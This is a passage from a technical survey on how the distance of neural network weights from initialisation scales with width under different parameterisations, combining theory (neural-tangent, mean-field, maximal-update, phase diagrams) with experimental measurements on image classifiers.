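Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, reduce the required width from an intermediate result of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, which they cite, to $n^2/\lambda_0^2$, up to logarithmic factors. They create the neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output signs, so that the network outputs exactly zero at the start. This lets them drop the $1/\sqrt m$ multiplier. Each neuron then moves by order $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, which makes it easier to keep $R'$ below $R$. Part of the reduction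 in width therefore comes from a larger output scale, which is the trade-off that Chizat and colleagues described. The total distance in this set-up falls as $1/\sqrt m$ instead of staying constant.

*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ReLU with a smooth activation function and trains both layers. It requires on the order of $n^{3/2}$ parameters, which corresponds to a width of order $n$ if the input dimension is about $\sqrt n$. *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks* (Eftekhari, Song and Cevher, 2019) reduces the number of parameters to order $n$ by using a modified gradient descent that weights the layers differently.

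| Result | Requirement | Value at $n=1{,}000$ | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | width $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $10^{18}$ neurons | ReLU |
| Munteanu and colleagues | width $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ | $10^6$ neurons | ReLU, paired neurons |
| Song and colleagues | $n^{3/2}$ parameters | about 32,000 parameters | smooth activation |
| Eftekhari and colleagues | $n$ parameters | 1,000 parameters | smooth activation, weighted gradient descent |

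The third column leaves out constants, logarithms and eigenvalues, so it shows only how the requirements grow. The eigenvalues can matter a great deal, because adding examples can lower $\lambda_0$ but never raise it. Published comparisons also mix counts of neurons with counts of parameters, and results for general data with results for favourable data. Song and colleagues list the intermediate result above as $n^2$, while Munteanu and colleagues list it as $n^4$ and explain that the lower figure requires well-spread inputs. The requirements are much larger for deep networks. Song and colleagues cite a bound of order $n^{24}L^{12}$ parameters for $L$ layers and an improvement to $n^8L^{12}$.

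For classification with the logistic loss, the required width can depend on how well the classes separate instead of on $\lambda_0$. Munteanu and colleagues prove that if the tangent kernel separates the classes with a margin $\gamma$, a width of order $\gamma^{-2}\log n$ is enough, down from $\gamma^{-8}\log n$ in earlier work. This width is modest for well-separated classes, but the margin can shrink as examples are added. In a hard case they construct, points around a circle have alternating labels. The number of times a two-layer ReLU network's output can change slope around the circle is at most proportional to its width, and the labels require a change every few points, so classifying every point correctly takes a width of at least order $n$.

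Some of these reductions come from a weaker condition on the kernel. To fit the data, gradient descent needs only the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ to stay away from zero, whereas laziness requires the whole kernel to stay nearly constant. Eftekhari and colleagues keep the weights inside a ball in which the smallest singular value of $J$ may fall to half of its starting bound, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel may fall to a quarter of its own. Gradient descent still reaches zero training error, but the network need not follow its linear expansion during training.

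## When does the distance shrink, stay constant or grow with width?

The distance from initialisation can shrink, stay constant or grow with width, depending on the parameterisation. With the $1/\sqrt m$ multiplier of the neural-tangent parameterisation, the total distance does not depend on width. With the mean-field multiplier of $1/m$ it grows as $\sqrt m$, and under the standard parameterisation it falls as $1/\sqrt m$. A constant distance also occurs under maximal-update scaling, where the network learns features, so it does not identify the lazy regime. The relative distance distinguishes the lazy regime from the feature-learning regime in a network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it falls with width in both, at different rates.

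### A multiplier of 1/m

The worked example of the previous section had one training input in 10 dimensions, a starting residual of 1, half of the neurons active, and fixed output weights of $+1$ or $-1$. If the multiplier is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the gradient for each active neuron has length $1/m$. There are $m/2$ active neurons, so

$$K=\frac m2\cdot\frac1{m^2}=\frac1{2m},\qquad \|\Delta^*\|=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}=\sqrt{2m}.$$

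In the linearised network, each active neuron moves by 2, whatever the width. The starting norm is $\sqrt{10m}$, so the relative distance is $\sqrt{2/10}$, or about 45%, at every width. The smaller kernel also slows training by a factor of $m$, which is why the mean-field learning rate is proportional to $m$.

The linear approximation fails here because a shift of 2 is larger than the typical starting value of $w_j\cdot x$, which is about 1. Among active neurons with negative output weights, 95% start with $w_j\cdot x$ between 0 and 2, and the shift switches these off. They make up about 24% of all neurons at any width, whereas under the neural-tangent multiplier the share that switched off fell as the network widened. Once off, a neuron contributes nothing, so moving it further cannot raise the output. The displacement that closes the gap in the linear model therefore raises the real network's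 output by only about 0.70.

With very small steps, we can also calculate the outcome for the real network. Nearly every active neuron with a negative output weight moves until it switches off, then stops. The neurons with positive output weights make up the shortfall, each moving by about 3.2. The total distance is about $1.68\sqrt m$.

| | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance, linear model | 14.1 | 141 |
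| Total distance, real network | 16.8 | 168 |
| Norm of the starting hidden weights | 31.6 | 316 |
| Relative distance, real network | 53% | 53% |

The linear model gives the right power of $m$ but the wrong constant. By the end of training, half of the initially active neurons are off, so the kernel at the training input has fallen to half its starting value. Extra width does not reduce this change.

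### The standard parameterisation

The standard parameterisation puts the factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in the starting output weights $a_j$ instead of in a multiplier. If only the hidden weights train, the result is the same as in the neural-tangent example, since a typical gradient still has length $1/\sqrt m$.

Training the output weights as well makes the linearised distance shrink with width. The gradient of the output with respect to $a_j$ is $\phi(w_j\cdot x)$, whose size does not shrink with width. Its square averages 1/2, so the output weights add about $m/2$ to the kernel, while the hidden weights add only 1/2. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 0.14 at $m=100$ and 0.014 at $m=10{,}000$.

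Nearly all of this movement is in the output layer. That layer starts with a norm of about 1, so its relative distance is 14% at the smaller width and 1.4% at the larger. The hidden weights move only $\sqrt2/m$ in total, and their relative distance falls as $m^{-3/2}$.

The growing kernel also limits the learning rate. Each step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta K$, so training diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $2/K$, or about $4/m$. In this example, a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only up to a width of about 40. Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, and found that the largest usable learning rate also fell as $1/m$ under the standard parameterisation but stayed constant under the maximal-update one.

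### One function, many distances

The factor of $\sqrt m$ between the distances of the mean-field and maximal-update versions of the same network is one case of a general rule from Yang and Hu. Write each weight matrix as $W=m^{-q}w$, where $w$ holds the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. For any $\theta$, the following changes leave the function as it was at every step:

- raise $q$ by $\theta$ in every layer;
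- multiply the starting values of $w$ by $m^{\theta}$;
- multiply the learning rate by $m^{2\theta}$.

The distance from initialisation is then $m^{\theta}$ times as large. For a neural-tangent network, the distance is constant in width at $\theta=0$, grows as $\sqrt m$ at $\theta=1/2$, and shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ at $\theta=-1/2$. All three versions are equally lazy and have the same relative distance.

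### Hidden matrices between two wide layers

Networks with two or more hidden layers contain $m$ by $m$ matrices, whose relative distance has to be interpreted differently. Yang and Hu show the scaling with a linear network whose output is $f=v^\top Wh$, where $h$ is the first hidden vector, $W$ the hidden matrix and $v$ the vector of output weights. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $vh^\top$, a rank-one matrix of norm $\|v\|\,\|h\|$. To remove a residual of 1 when only $W$ changes, $W$ must move a distance of at least $1/(\|v\|\,\|h\|)$.

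The entries of $h$ are of order 1, so $\|h\|$ is about $\sqrt m$. Under the standard parameterisation, $\|v\|$ is about 1 and $W$ moves by $1/\sqrt m$. The neural-tangent parameterisation multiplies both the starting matrix and its displacement by $\sqrt m$, so their ratio stays the same. Maximal-update scaling divides the output by a further $\sqrt m$, which makes the gradient $\sqrt m$ times smaller, so $W$ must move by about 1.

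The table below shows relative changes, which are the distances divided by the starting norms of about $\sqrt m$ (Frobenius) and 2 (spectral). It sets all other constants to 1.

| | Norm | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-tangent | Frobenius | 1% | 0.01% | $1/m$ |
| Neural-tangent | spectral | 5% | 0.5% | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Maximal-update | Frobenius | 10% | 1% | $1/\sqrt m$ |
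| Maximal-update | spectral | 50% | 50% | constant |

The spectral rows match how much the change in $W$ affects the hidden vector $Wh$, whose length is about $\sqrt m$. The change adds a vector of length about 1 under neural-tangent scaling and about $\sqrt m$ under maximal-update scaling. Features therefore change at any width under maximal-update scaling, even though the relative Frobenius distance goes to zero as width grows. The individual entries are even more misleading, since at $m=10{,}000$ they start at about 0.01 and change by only about 0.0001 under maximal-update scaling.

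The relative L2 (Frobenius) distance of a hidden matrix therefore falls with width in both regimes, but faster in the lazy one. On Karkada's continuous scale, where the change in the hidden vector grows as $m^r$, the matrix must change by about $m^{r-1/2}$ in spectral norm. Its relative Frobenius distance scales as $m^{r-1}$, with an exponent that runs from $-1$ at the lazy end to $-1/2$ at the rich end. Karkada argues that $r$ is the only free parameter left if the output changes at a rate that does not depend on width, each layer's change helps to reduce the loss, and no layer is effectively frozen.

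If the relative Frobenius distance stayed constant as width grew, the weights would move too much. With low-rank updates, the spectral norm of the change would grow as $\sqrt m$, and the hidden vectors would grow without bound. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to optimisation methods that keep each update's Frobenius norm proportional to that of the weights, and they correct the rule by dividing by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension.

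A wide standard network can't reach the feature-learning regime just by taking larger steps. Yang and Hu show that raising the learning rate from order $1/m$ to order $1/\sqrt m$ would change each entry of the hidden vector by order 1 on the first step. But the change points along the output weights, so the output layer adds $m$ contributions of the same sign instead of random sign, and the output jumps by order $\sqrt m$. Dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ prevents this jump but makes the starting output tend to zero. Yang and Hu prove that every feature-learning limit in the family they study starts from a zero output.

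Yang and colleagues also included networks with neural-tangent scaling in their experiment on aeroplanes and cars. In these networks, the relative spectral change of the middle matrix and the relative change of the hidden vector both fell as $1/\sqrt m$ instead of staying constant. They also measured how closely the output weights align with the hidden vector, on a scale from 0 to 1. This alignment is of order $1/\sqrt m$ at the start. Training raised it to order 1 under maximal-update scaling but left it at order $1/\sqrt m$ under neural-tangent scaling.

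The agreement was better than the theory guarantees. The scaling argument assumes far fewer training steps than hidden units, but these runs took 10,000 steps, more than twice the largest width.

### The cases side by side

The table applies when all layers train until the network fits the data, with the number of examples and the input dimension held fixed. The mean-field entries for hidden matrices are blank because Yang and Hu define that parameterisation only for one hidden layer.

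| Parameterisation | Distance, one hidden layer | Relative distance, one hidden layer | Hidden matrix, relative Frobenius | Hidden matrix, relative spectral | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | lazy |
| Neural-tangent | constant | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | lazy |
| Mean-field | $\sqrt m$ | constant | – | – | feature learning |
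| Maximal-update | constant | constant | $1/\sqrt m$ | constant | feature learning |

The total distance of a deep network also stays constant with width under both neural-tangent and maximal-update scaling. The hidden matrices dominate the network's starting norm, which grows as $m$ under neural-tangent scaling and as $\sqrt m$ under maximal-update scaling. The relative distance of the whole network therefore falls as $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt m$ respectively, like that of the hidden matrices.

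These scalings are for plain gradient descent. Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, changes the learning rates that each rule requires.

### A phase diagram for one hidden layer

The four parameterisations are isolated points in a larger space of choices. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) maps that space for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It lets the output multiplier $c$ and the starting standard deviations $s_a$ of the output weights and $s_w$ of the hidden neurons' input weights $w_j$ vary as powers of the width.

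After rescaling the weights and the training time, only two combinations matter:

$$c\,s_a s_w\sim m^{-\gamma},\qquad \frac{s_a}{s_w}\sim m^{-\gamma'}.$$

The first exponent, $\gamma$, sets how small each neuron's initial contribution to the output is. The second, $\gamma'$, sets how small the output weights are relative to the input weights.

The paper classifies each point by the largest relative distance the input weights reach from initialisation during training. As $m$ grows, this distance tends to zero in the linear regime, to a constant in the critical regime and to infinity in the condensed regime. The definition leaves out the output weights because the network is already linear in them. They can move far without spoiling the linear approximation, as long as the input weights stay close to their initial values.

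| Initialisation | $\gamma$ | $\gamma'$ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Neural-tangent | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | critical |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | critical |

Although Xavier initialisation has no multiplier, it is at the same point as the mean-field model because the ReLU satisfies $\phi(\sqrt m\,z)=\sqrt m\,\phi(z)$. The factors of $\sqrt m$ in the maximal-update formula therefore cancel, leaving $\sum_j a_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ with both variances equal to $1/m$. When $m$ is much larger than the input dimension, Xavier initialisation gives the same variances up to a factor of 2. The choice between two standard initialisations can therefore decide whether the relative distance vanishes with width. The distance bounds of Ye, Zhu and colleagues divide these initialisations in the same way.

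### Where the boundary lies

The network is in the linear regime if $\gamma<1$ or $\gamma'>\gamma-1$, and in the condensed regime if $\gamma>1$ and $\gamma'<\gamma-1$. Luo and colleagues first derive this boundary by asking how large an output the network can produce near its starting point.

If small changes align the contributions of all $m$ neurons, the output is of order $m\,c\,s_as_w=m^{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma<1$ this is much larger than a target of order 1, so small relative changes are enough to fit the target.

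For $\gamma>1$ it is too little, and some weights must grow. The output weights can grow with little change in the input weights if they start much smaller than the input weights. Training with very small steps keeps $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ constant for each ReLU neuron, so when $a_j$ grows from near zero to a size $A$, $\|w_j\|^2$ rises by only $A^2$, which is negligible while $A$ is much smaller than $s_w$. Before $A$ reaches $s_w$, the output can grow to order $m\,c\,s_w^2=m^{1-\gamma+\gamma'}$, which exceeds 1 in a wide network if $\gamma'>\gamma-1$. If $\gamma'$ is smaller, the input weights must also grow by a factor that increases with width.

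Two theorems make the argument rigorous on either side of the boundary, but not on it. For $\gamma<1$, the relative distance of the input weights is at most of order $m^{\gamma-1}\log m$. At the neural-tangent value of $\gamma=1/2$ this is $1/\sqrt m$ apart from the logarithm, in agreement with the direct calculation. In the condensed regime, the relative distance grows at least as fast as

$$m^{(\gamma-1-\max(\gamma',0))/2}.$$

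The first theorem requires invertible kernel matrices and, for $\gamma\le1/2$, zero output at initialisation. The second theorem assumes without proof that training reaches a low loss in most of the condensed regime.

### Experiments on the phase diagram

To test the predicted boundary, Luo and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 hidden neurons on four data points in one dimension. For each pair of exponents, they plotted the relative distance of the input weights against width on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. A negative slope indicates the linear regime, and a positive slope indicates the condensed regime. The slope changed sign close to the predicted boundary. Networks with the same $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ but different multipliers and starting variances had very similar slopes, which supports the reduction to two exponents. A second diagram, for networks trained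 with squared loss to output the digit shown in an MNIST image, looked much the same.

The slope is more useful than any single distance, because a finite network always has a finite relative distance. But this use of the slope assumes that the power law continues beyond the widths tested, and a power law can easily fit four data points.

The trained functions also differed. With 1,000 neurons and $\gamma'=0$, the network joined the four points with a jagged curve at $\gamma=0.5$, a smooth curve at the mean-field value of $\gamma=1$ and nearly straight segments at $\gamma=1.75$. At $\gamma=0.5$, training barely changed the directions of the neurons' weight vectors. At $\gamma=1.75$, the weight vectors of the neurons that contributed noticeably to the output clustered around a few directions, which gives the condensed regime its name. In networks of up to a million neurons, this clustering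 became sharper with width in the condensed regime and stayed at about the same level in the critical regime.

### All the weights or only the input weights

The relative distance of all the weights together gives a different boundary, which was $\gamma=1$ in Luo and colleagues' experiments, regardless of $\gamma'$. When $\gamma>1$ and $\gamma'>\gamma-1$, this distance is large, but training remains linear because the output weights account for the movement.

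These relative distances use weights divided by their own layer's starting standard deviation. In the original weights, the trend with width can reverse. An example is $\gamma=3/2$ and $\gamma'=1$, with no multiplier, $s_w=m^{-1/4}$ and $s_a=m^{-5/4}$. At $m=10{,}000$, the input weights start at about 0.1 and the output weights at about 0.00001. To fit a target of order 1, the output weights must grow to about 0.001, a hundred times their starting size. In the rescaled weights, the network's relative distance is large and grows as $\sqrt m$. In the original weights, it is at most about 1% and falls as $1/\sqrt m$, because the input weights dominate the starting norm. Each layer's relative distance is the same in both versions, so it is the safer quantity to report.

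### Extension to deeper networks

*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) extends the linear side of the diagram to fully connected networks of any fixed depth. If the scale of the network's output at initialisation grows as any positive power of $m$, gradient descent reaches zero training loss while all the weights stay relatively close to their starting values. This holds regardless of how the scale is divided among the layers.

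The exponent is 1/2 for neural-tangent scaling, which puts it well inside the lazy region, and 0 for mean-field scaling, which puts it on the region's edge. For one hidden layer, the exponent corresponds to $1-\gamma$, which reproduces the boundary at $\gamma=1$ for all the weights together.

The proof requires a smooth activation function, such as a scaled SiLU (a smooth variant of the ReLU), so it does not cover the ReLU. It also does not establish where deep networks condense. The same research group has mapped the regimes of three-layer ReLU networks, but only by experiment.

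### The crossover at finite width

A phase diagram describes the limit of infinite width, whereas a real network has one width and one output scale. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measured where the change of regime occurs in such networks. They trained the function

$$F(x)=\alpha\,[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)],$$

where $f$ is a network in the neural-tangent parameterisation. Subtracting the starting output makes $F$ zero at the start. Holding $\alpha$ fixed as the network widens gives the neural-tangent limit, and setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$ gives mean-field scaling.

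The main experiments used networks with three hidden layers and a smoothed ReLU, trained on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing sorted into two classes. Across the experiments, $\alpha$ ranged over 11 orders of magnitude. Each run stopped when every training example was classified correctly with a margin of at least 1, so the comparison is between networks that fit the training data equally well.

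The regime depended on the product $\alpha\sqrt m$. In the paper's plot of the tangent kernel's relative change against this product, the curves for different widths coincided. The crossover came at $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt m$, where the change in the kernel was about as large as its initial norm. Up to a constant factor, that is $\alpha=0.1$ for width 100 and $\alpha=0.01$ for width 10,000.

The relative kernel change fell as $(\alpha\sqrt m)^{-1}$ on the lazy side and scaled as about $(\alpha\sqrt m)^{-1.3}$ on the feature-learning side. If the constant is 1, the feature-learning scaling implies that the kernel changes by roughly 400 times its starting norm at $\alpha\sqrt m=0.01$. ReLU networks also had an intermediate range in which the change fell only as $\alpha^{-1/2}$.

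The test error changed at the same crossover. It varied with $\alpha$ between two levels, and for $\alpha\sqrt m$ above about 1,000 it matched the error of a model whose kernel was frozen at its starting value. This evidence is weaker because the paper shifted and stretched each curve to a common height before comparing widths, so the agreement between widths confirms where the error changes but not by how much.

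Test error is a poor guide to which regime a network is in. Fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime, whereas convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. In both regimes, test error fell as networks got wider and the random differences between training runs shrank.

Geiger and colleagues explain the crossover by comparing the time lazy training takes with the time the features take to change. With their scaling of the loss, the lazy training time depends on neither $\alpha$ nor $m$. The inputs to the hidden neurons drift at a rate of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$, so they change substantially after a time of order $\alpha\sqrt m$. When $\alpha\sqrt m$ is large, the network fits the data before its features have changed, and when it is small, the features change while most of the residual remains.

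In the second case, the output weights and the hidden vectors first become aligned, which raises $f$ by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, still too little to fit the data. The paper then assumes that all layers keep growing in the same direction by a common factor of $(\alpha\sqrt m)^{-1/(L+1)}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. This predicts an exponent of $-1.5$ for the kernel change with three hidden layers, fairly close to the measured $-1.3$. The paper presents the argument as a heuristic.

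The same estimates imply a distance from initialisation. On the lazy side it is of order $1/\alpha$. On the feature-learning side, the weights have moved by about $\sqrt m$ when the features start to change, and the later growth multiplies this distance:

$$D\sim\sqrt m\,(\alpha\sqrt m)^{-1/(L+1)}.$$

The two expressions agree at the crossover, where both equal $\sqrt m$. For three hidden layers and a fixed $\alpha$, the distance should therefore grow as $m^{3/8}$ until $m$ reaches about $1/\alpha^2$ and then stay constant. With $\alpha=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, the distance is about 18 at a width of 100, 42 at 1,000 and 100 at 10,000, and stays at 100 in wider networks. Even with the same parameterisation, data and stopping rule, an experiment would show a growing distance if it covered only widths below 10,000 and a constant distance if it covered only larger ones.

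## What has been measured in classifiers of different widths?

In small image classifiers trained with SGD, the total distance from initialisation usually stays about the same or falls as the network widens, and each neuron's weights move less. The distance grows with the number of training examples and with the share of wrong labels. Researchers first measured it to explain why networks with far more parameters than examples still classify new data well. The distance explains this poorly, partly because more training data increases it while lowering the test error.

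### Four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of equal width, using SGD with batches of 64. In one set of runs they minimised cross-entropy on MNIST until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The other runs used squared loss. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, gives their settings:

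| Data | Labels | Learning rate | Training stops when the loss reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | true | 0.01, momentum 0.9 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | true | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | random | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, two classes | partly random | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The distance from initialisation stayed roughly constant or fell with width on both datasets, with both losses, and with both true and random labels. In some runs it rose slightly at very large widths, in proportion to the logarithm of width. The gap between training and test performance stayed constant or shrank as the networks widened.

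Not all of these networks had fully fitted their data. Some runs ended at about 1% of the starting loss, but others, including those with noisy labels, ended at about 10%. When the squared loss falls to 10% of its starting value, the residual is still about 32% of its original length, so the distances for noisy labels understate how far the weights would have to move to memorise every label.

### Single neurons and single layers

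In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) used a simpler network and a wider range of sizes, training ReLU networks with one hidden layer at 13 widths from 8 to 32,768. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Training stopped when cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), whichever came first.

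On CIFAR-10, the distance moved by a typical hidden neuron fell faster than $1/\sqrt m$ as the width $m$ grew, so the total distance moved by the hidden layer also fell. The norm of the trained hidden weights eventually rose with width, but only because the norm of the starting weights did. In the smallest networks, many neurons' trained weight vectors were almost at right angles to their starting ones. A vector that turns by 90 degrees must move at least its starting length, so these networks were far from lazy. In the largest networks, the trained vectors pointed almost the same way as the starting ones.

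The output layer's distance from initialisation, by contrast, was close to the norm of its trained weights, which suggests that its starting values contributed little to the final ones. Training can therefore rewrite the output layer almost completely while barely moving the hidden layer. In a network with one hidden layer, this is still compatible with linear training, as in the phase diagram of Luo and colleagues.

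Du and colleagues tested their theorem on 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with labels drawn from a normal distribution. After 100 epochs of gradient descent at a fixed step size, the largest distance moved by any neuron was smaller in wider networks, as was the share of neuron–example pairs in which the neuron had switched on or off. Comparing the networks at equal epochs probably did not create this trend, because the wider networks also reduced their error faster. The paper gives no slope, so the result supports the direction of the predicted $1/\sqrt m$ law but not its exponent.

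Lee and colleagues reported slopes for networks with three hidden layers and the neural-tangent parameterisation. The relative change fell as $1/\sqrt m$ in the input and output layers and as $1/m$ in the matrices between hidden layers. Both exponents match the theory. This experiment is also the closest to the theory's assumptions, since it used a tiny dataset, full-batch gradient descent and squared loss.

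### One measurement under two initialisations

*Robustness in deep learning* compares a standard initialisation with one designed to prevent lazy training. It defines a lazy-training ratio, the sum of the layers' distances from initialisation divided by the sum of their starting norms:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_l\|W_l(t)-W_l(0)\|_F}{\sum_l\|W_l(0)\|_F}.$$

The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 16,384 neurons and trained for 50 epochs with cross-entropy. Under He initialisation, which sets the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the ratio was small, almost constant during training, and lower in wider networks. In the second set, where all initial weights had a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, the ratio was much larger and rose almost linearly until the learning rate dropped after epoch 25.

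It is less clear how this second ratio depends on width. The paper's text describes a trend similar to the one under He initialisation, but its figure caption describes a rise followed by a fall. Either trend is harder to interpret because the starting norm also changes with width. With a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, the norm shrinks as $m^{-3/2}$, a factor of about 33,000 between the narrowest and the widest network. If the ratio falls at large widths, the absolute distance must be falling even faster than the starting norm.

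Unfinished training could produce such a fall. The gradient of each layer is proportional to the weights of the other layer, so a network that starts very close to zero learns extremely slowly at first. After 50 epochs, the widest networks may have been less fully trained than the narrower ones. Comparing the networks at equal training error would show whether this explains the fall.

### Measured and predicted slopes

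The predictions in the last column of this table are for networks much wider than their input dimension.

| Experiment | Quantity | Compared at | Measured trend with width | Predicted trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | total distance | equal margin or loss | flat or falling, sometimes a slight rise | constant under Xavier |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | distance per hidden neuron | equal loss or 1,000 epochs | falls faster than $1/\sqrt m$ | $m^{-3/2}$ under He, $1/\sqrt m$ under Xavier |
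| Du and colleagues | largest distance of any neuron | 100 epochs | falls | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Lee and colleagues | relative distance per layer | 131,072 steps | $1/\sqrt m$ for outer layers, $1/m$ for hidden matrices | the same |
| *Robustness in deep learning*, He | lazy-training ratio | 50 epochs | falls | $1/m$ |

Nagarajan and Kolter's curves are flat, although the standard parameterisation predicts a distance that falls as $1/\sqrt m$. The first layer may explain the discrepancy. Their paper specifies Xavier initialisation, under which the first layer's variance, $2/(d+m)$, shrinks as the network widens, whereas under He initialisation it stays at $2/d$.

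The effect on distance follows from the tangent kernel. The squared gradient of a layer is the squared length of the vector entering it, multiplied by the squared length of the error signal coming back from the output. For a ReLU network with four hidden layers, one output and an input of length 1, adding up the five weight matrices gives approximately

$$K_{\text{Xavier}}=\frac18+\frac78\cdot\frac{m}{m+d},\qquad K_{\text{He}}=1+\frac{4m}{d}.$$

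The Xavier kernel levels off at 1, while the He kernel grows without limit. In the linearised network, the distance needed to remove a residual of 1 is $1/\sqrt K$. For MNIST, with $d=784$, the distances are:

| Initialisation | $m=100$ | $m=1{,}000$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| He | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Under Xavier initialisation, a hundredfold increase in width only halves the distance, mostly below a width of 1,000. This resembles the measured curves, which fell or stayed flat. It also explains how one learning rate could work at every width, since the largest stable step depends on the kernel. Under He initialisation, the distance follows the $1/\sqrt m$ law only at large widths. Between widths of 100 and 1,000 it halves, whereas the law predicts a fall by a factor of 3.2.

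A distance that stays constant as width grows is not a sign of lazy training in these networks. As with one hidden layer, Xavier initialisation is equivalent to the maximal-update parameterisation for bias-free ReLU networks much wider than their input. The theory then predicts that the networks learn features while the distance stays constant across widths.

The loss is another source of disagreement. The scaling laws assume squared loss and a residual of order 1, but reaching a margin of 10 requires a much larger change in the output. In the linear model, the distance is proportional to that change, so a margin of 10 instead of 1 moves the weights about ten times as far and takes the network further from the range in which the linear model holds. None of this explains the slight logarithmic rise, though noise from small batches might contribute to it by adding movement that fitting the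 data does not require.

### Later measurements

More recent work mostly confirms the direction of the trend on similar tasks. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* found that, for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the distance fell slowly with width in networks that learned rotated versions of the dataset one after another. Its theory assumes that the relative change between tasks has an upper limit that falls as a power of the width. The paper supports this assumption with such measurements rather than a proof.

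*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) tested a consequence of small weight movement by comparing the predictions of trained networks with those of their linearised versions on new data from the same source. The largest difference between the predictions shrank as width increased. This is more direct evidence of linear training than a short distance from initialisation, but it does not measure how far the weights moved.

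These experiments used small images or artificial data, and mostly fully connected networks. They do not establish how the distance from initialisation scales with width in large modern classifiers, where depth, normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers can all change it.

### More examples, wrong labels and smaller batches

Nagarajan and Kolter found that with true labels, the distance from initialisation grew with the number of training examples $n$, typically between $n^{0.25}$ and $n^{0.4}$. At those rates, 16 times as many examples would increase the distance by a factor of 2 to 3. The growth was steeper in narrow networks and with noisy labels. At a fixed number of examples, the distance rose with the share of wrong labels, and more sharply when the training set was large.

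The linear theory gives a reference point for these exponents. In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix average 1/2. If the labels are random signs and the starting output is zero, the expected squared distance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{\lambda_i}\ge 2n,$$

so the distance grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. For a simple target it need not grow at all. Exponents of 0.25 to 0.4 lie between these two cases, as one would expect if real labels are mostly simple but include some examples that are hard to fit.

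Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) looked more closely at sample size in a second paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained their main MNIST network, which had a width of 1,024, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step until 99% of the examples had a margin of 10. The distance grew with sample size $n$ at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, with the strongest growth in the first layer. It still grew as about $n^{0.35}$ with squared loss and a stopping value of 0.05, so the growth was not specific to cross-entropy, which has no minimum at a finite distance.

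The paper also compares pairs of networks trained from the same starting weights on two independent samples of the data. The distance between the two trained networks grew with $n$ at a similar rate to the distance from initialisation. Two runs on the same examples in a different order also ended further apart as the dataset grew. Yet every network on the straight line between two solutions trained on different samples had the same test error as those solutions. Part of the movement therefore depends on the choice and order of training examples and has little effect on accuracy.

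Distance also depends on batch size. With 16,384 examples, smaller batches led to larger distances, perhaps because they make the updates noisier. So two networks of the same width can differ in distance solely because their training settings differ.

### Distance as a measure of capacity

Nagarajan and Kolter originally asked why test performance does not get worse as networks gain parameters. A network with enough parameters can fit random labels, so the full set of functions it can represent is too large to explain its success on new data. But if training always ends within a fixed distance of the initial weights, only the functions within that distance matter. If the capacity of this smaller set does not depend on width, adding neurons should not worsen test performance.

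Rademacher complexity is one way to measure capacity. Assign each training example a random sign $\xi_i$, find the function in the set whose outputs best match the signs, and average the quality of the match:

$$\mathcal R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\xi\left[\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i)\right].$$

A set of functions that can match any signs has a high complexity. A low complexity guarantees that training and test error are close.

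For linear networks, in which the hidden units apply no nonlinearity, Nagarajan gives the following bound for all networks with $L$ weight layers within a distance $D$ of a Xavier initialisation:

$$\mathcal R=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L\,c^L(D+1)^L\max_i\|x_i\|}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

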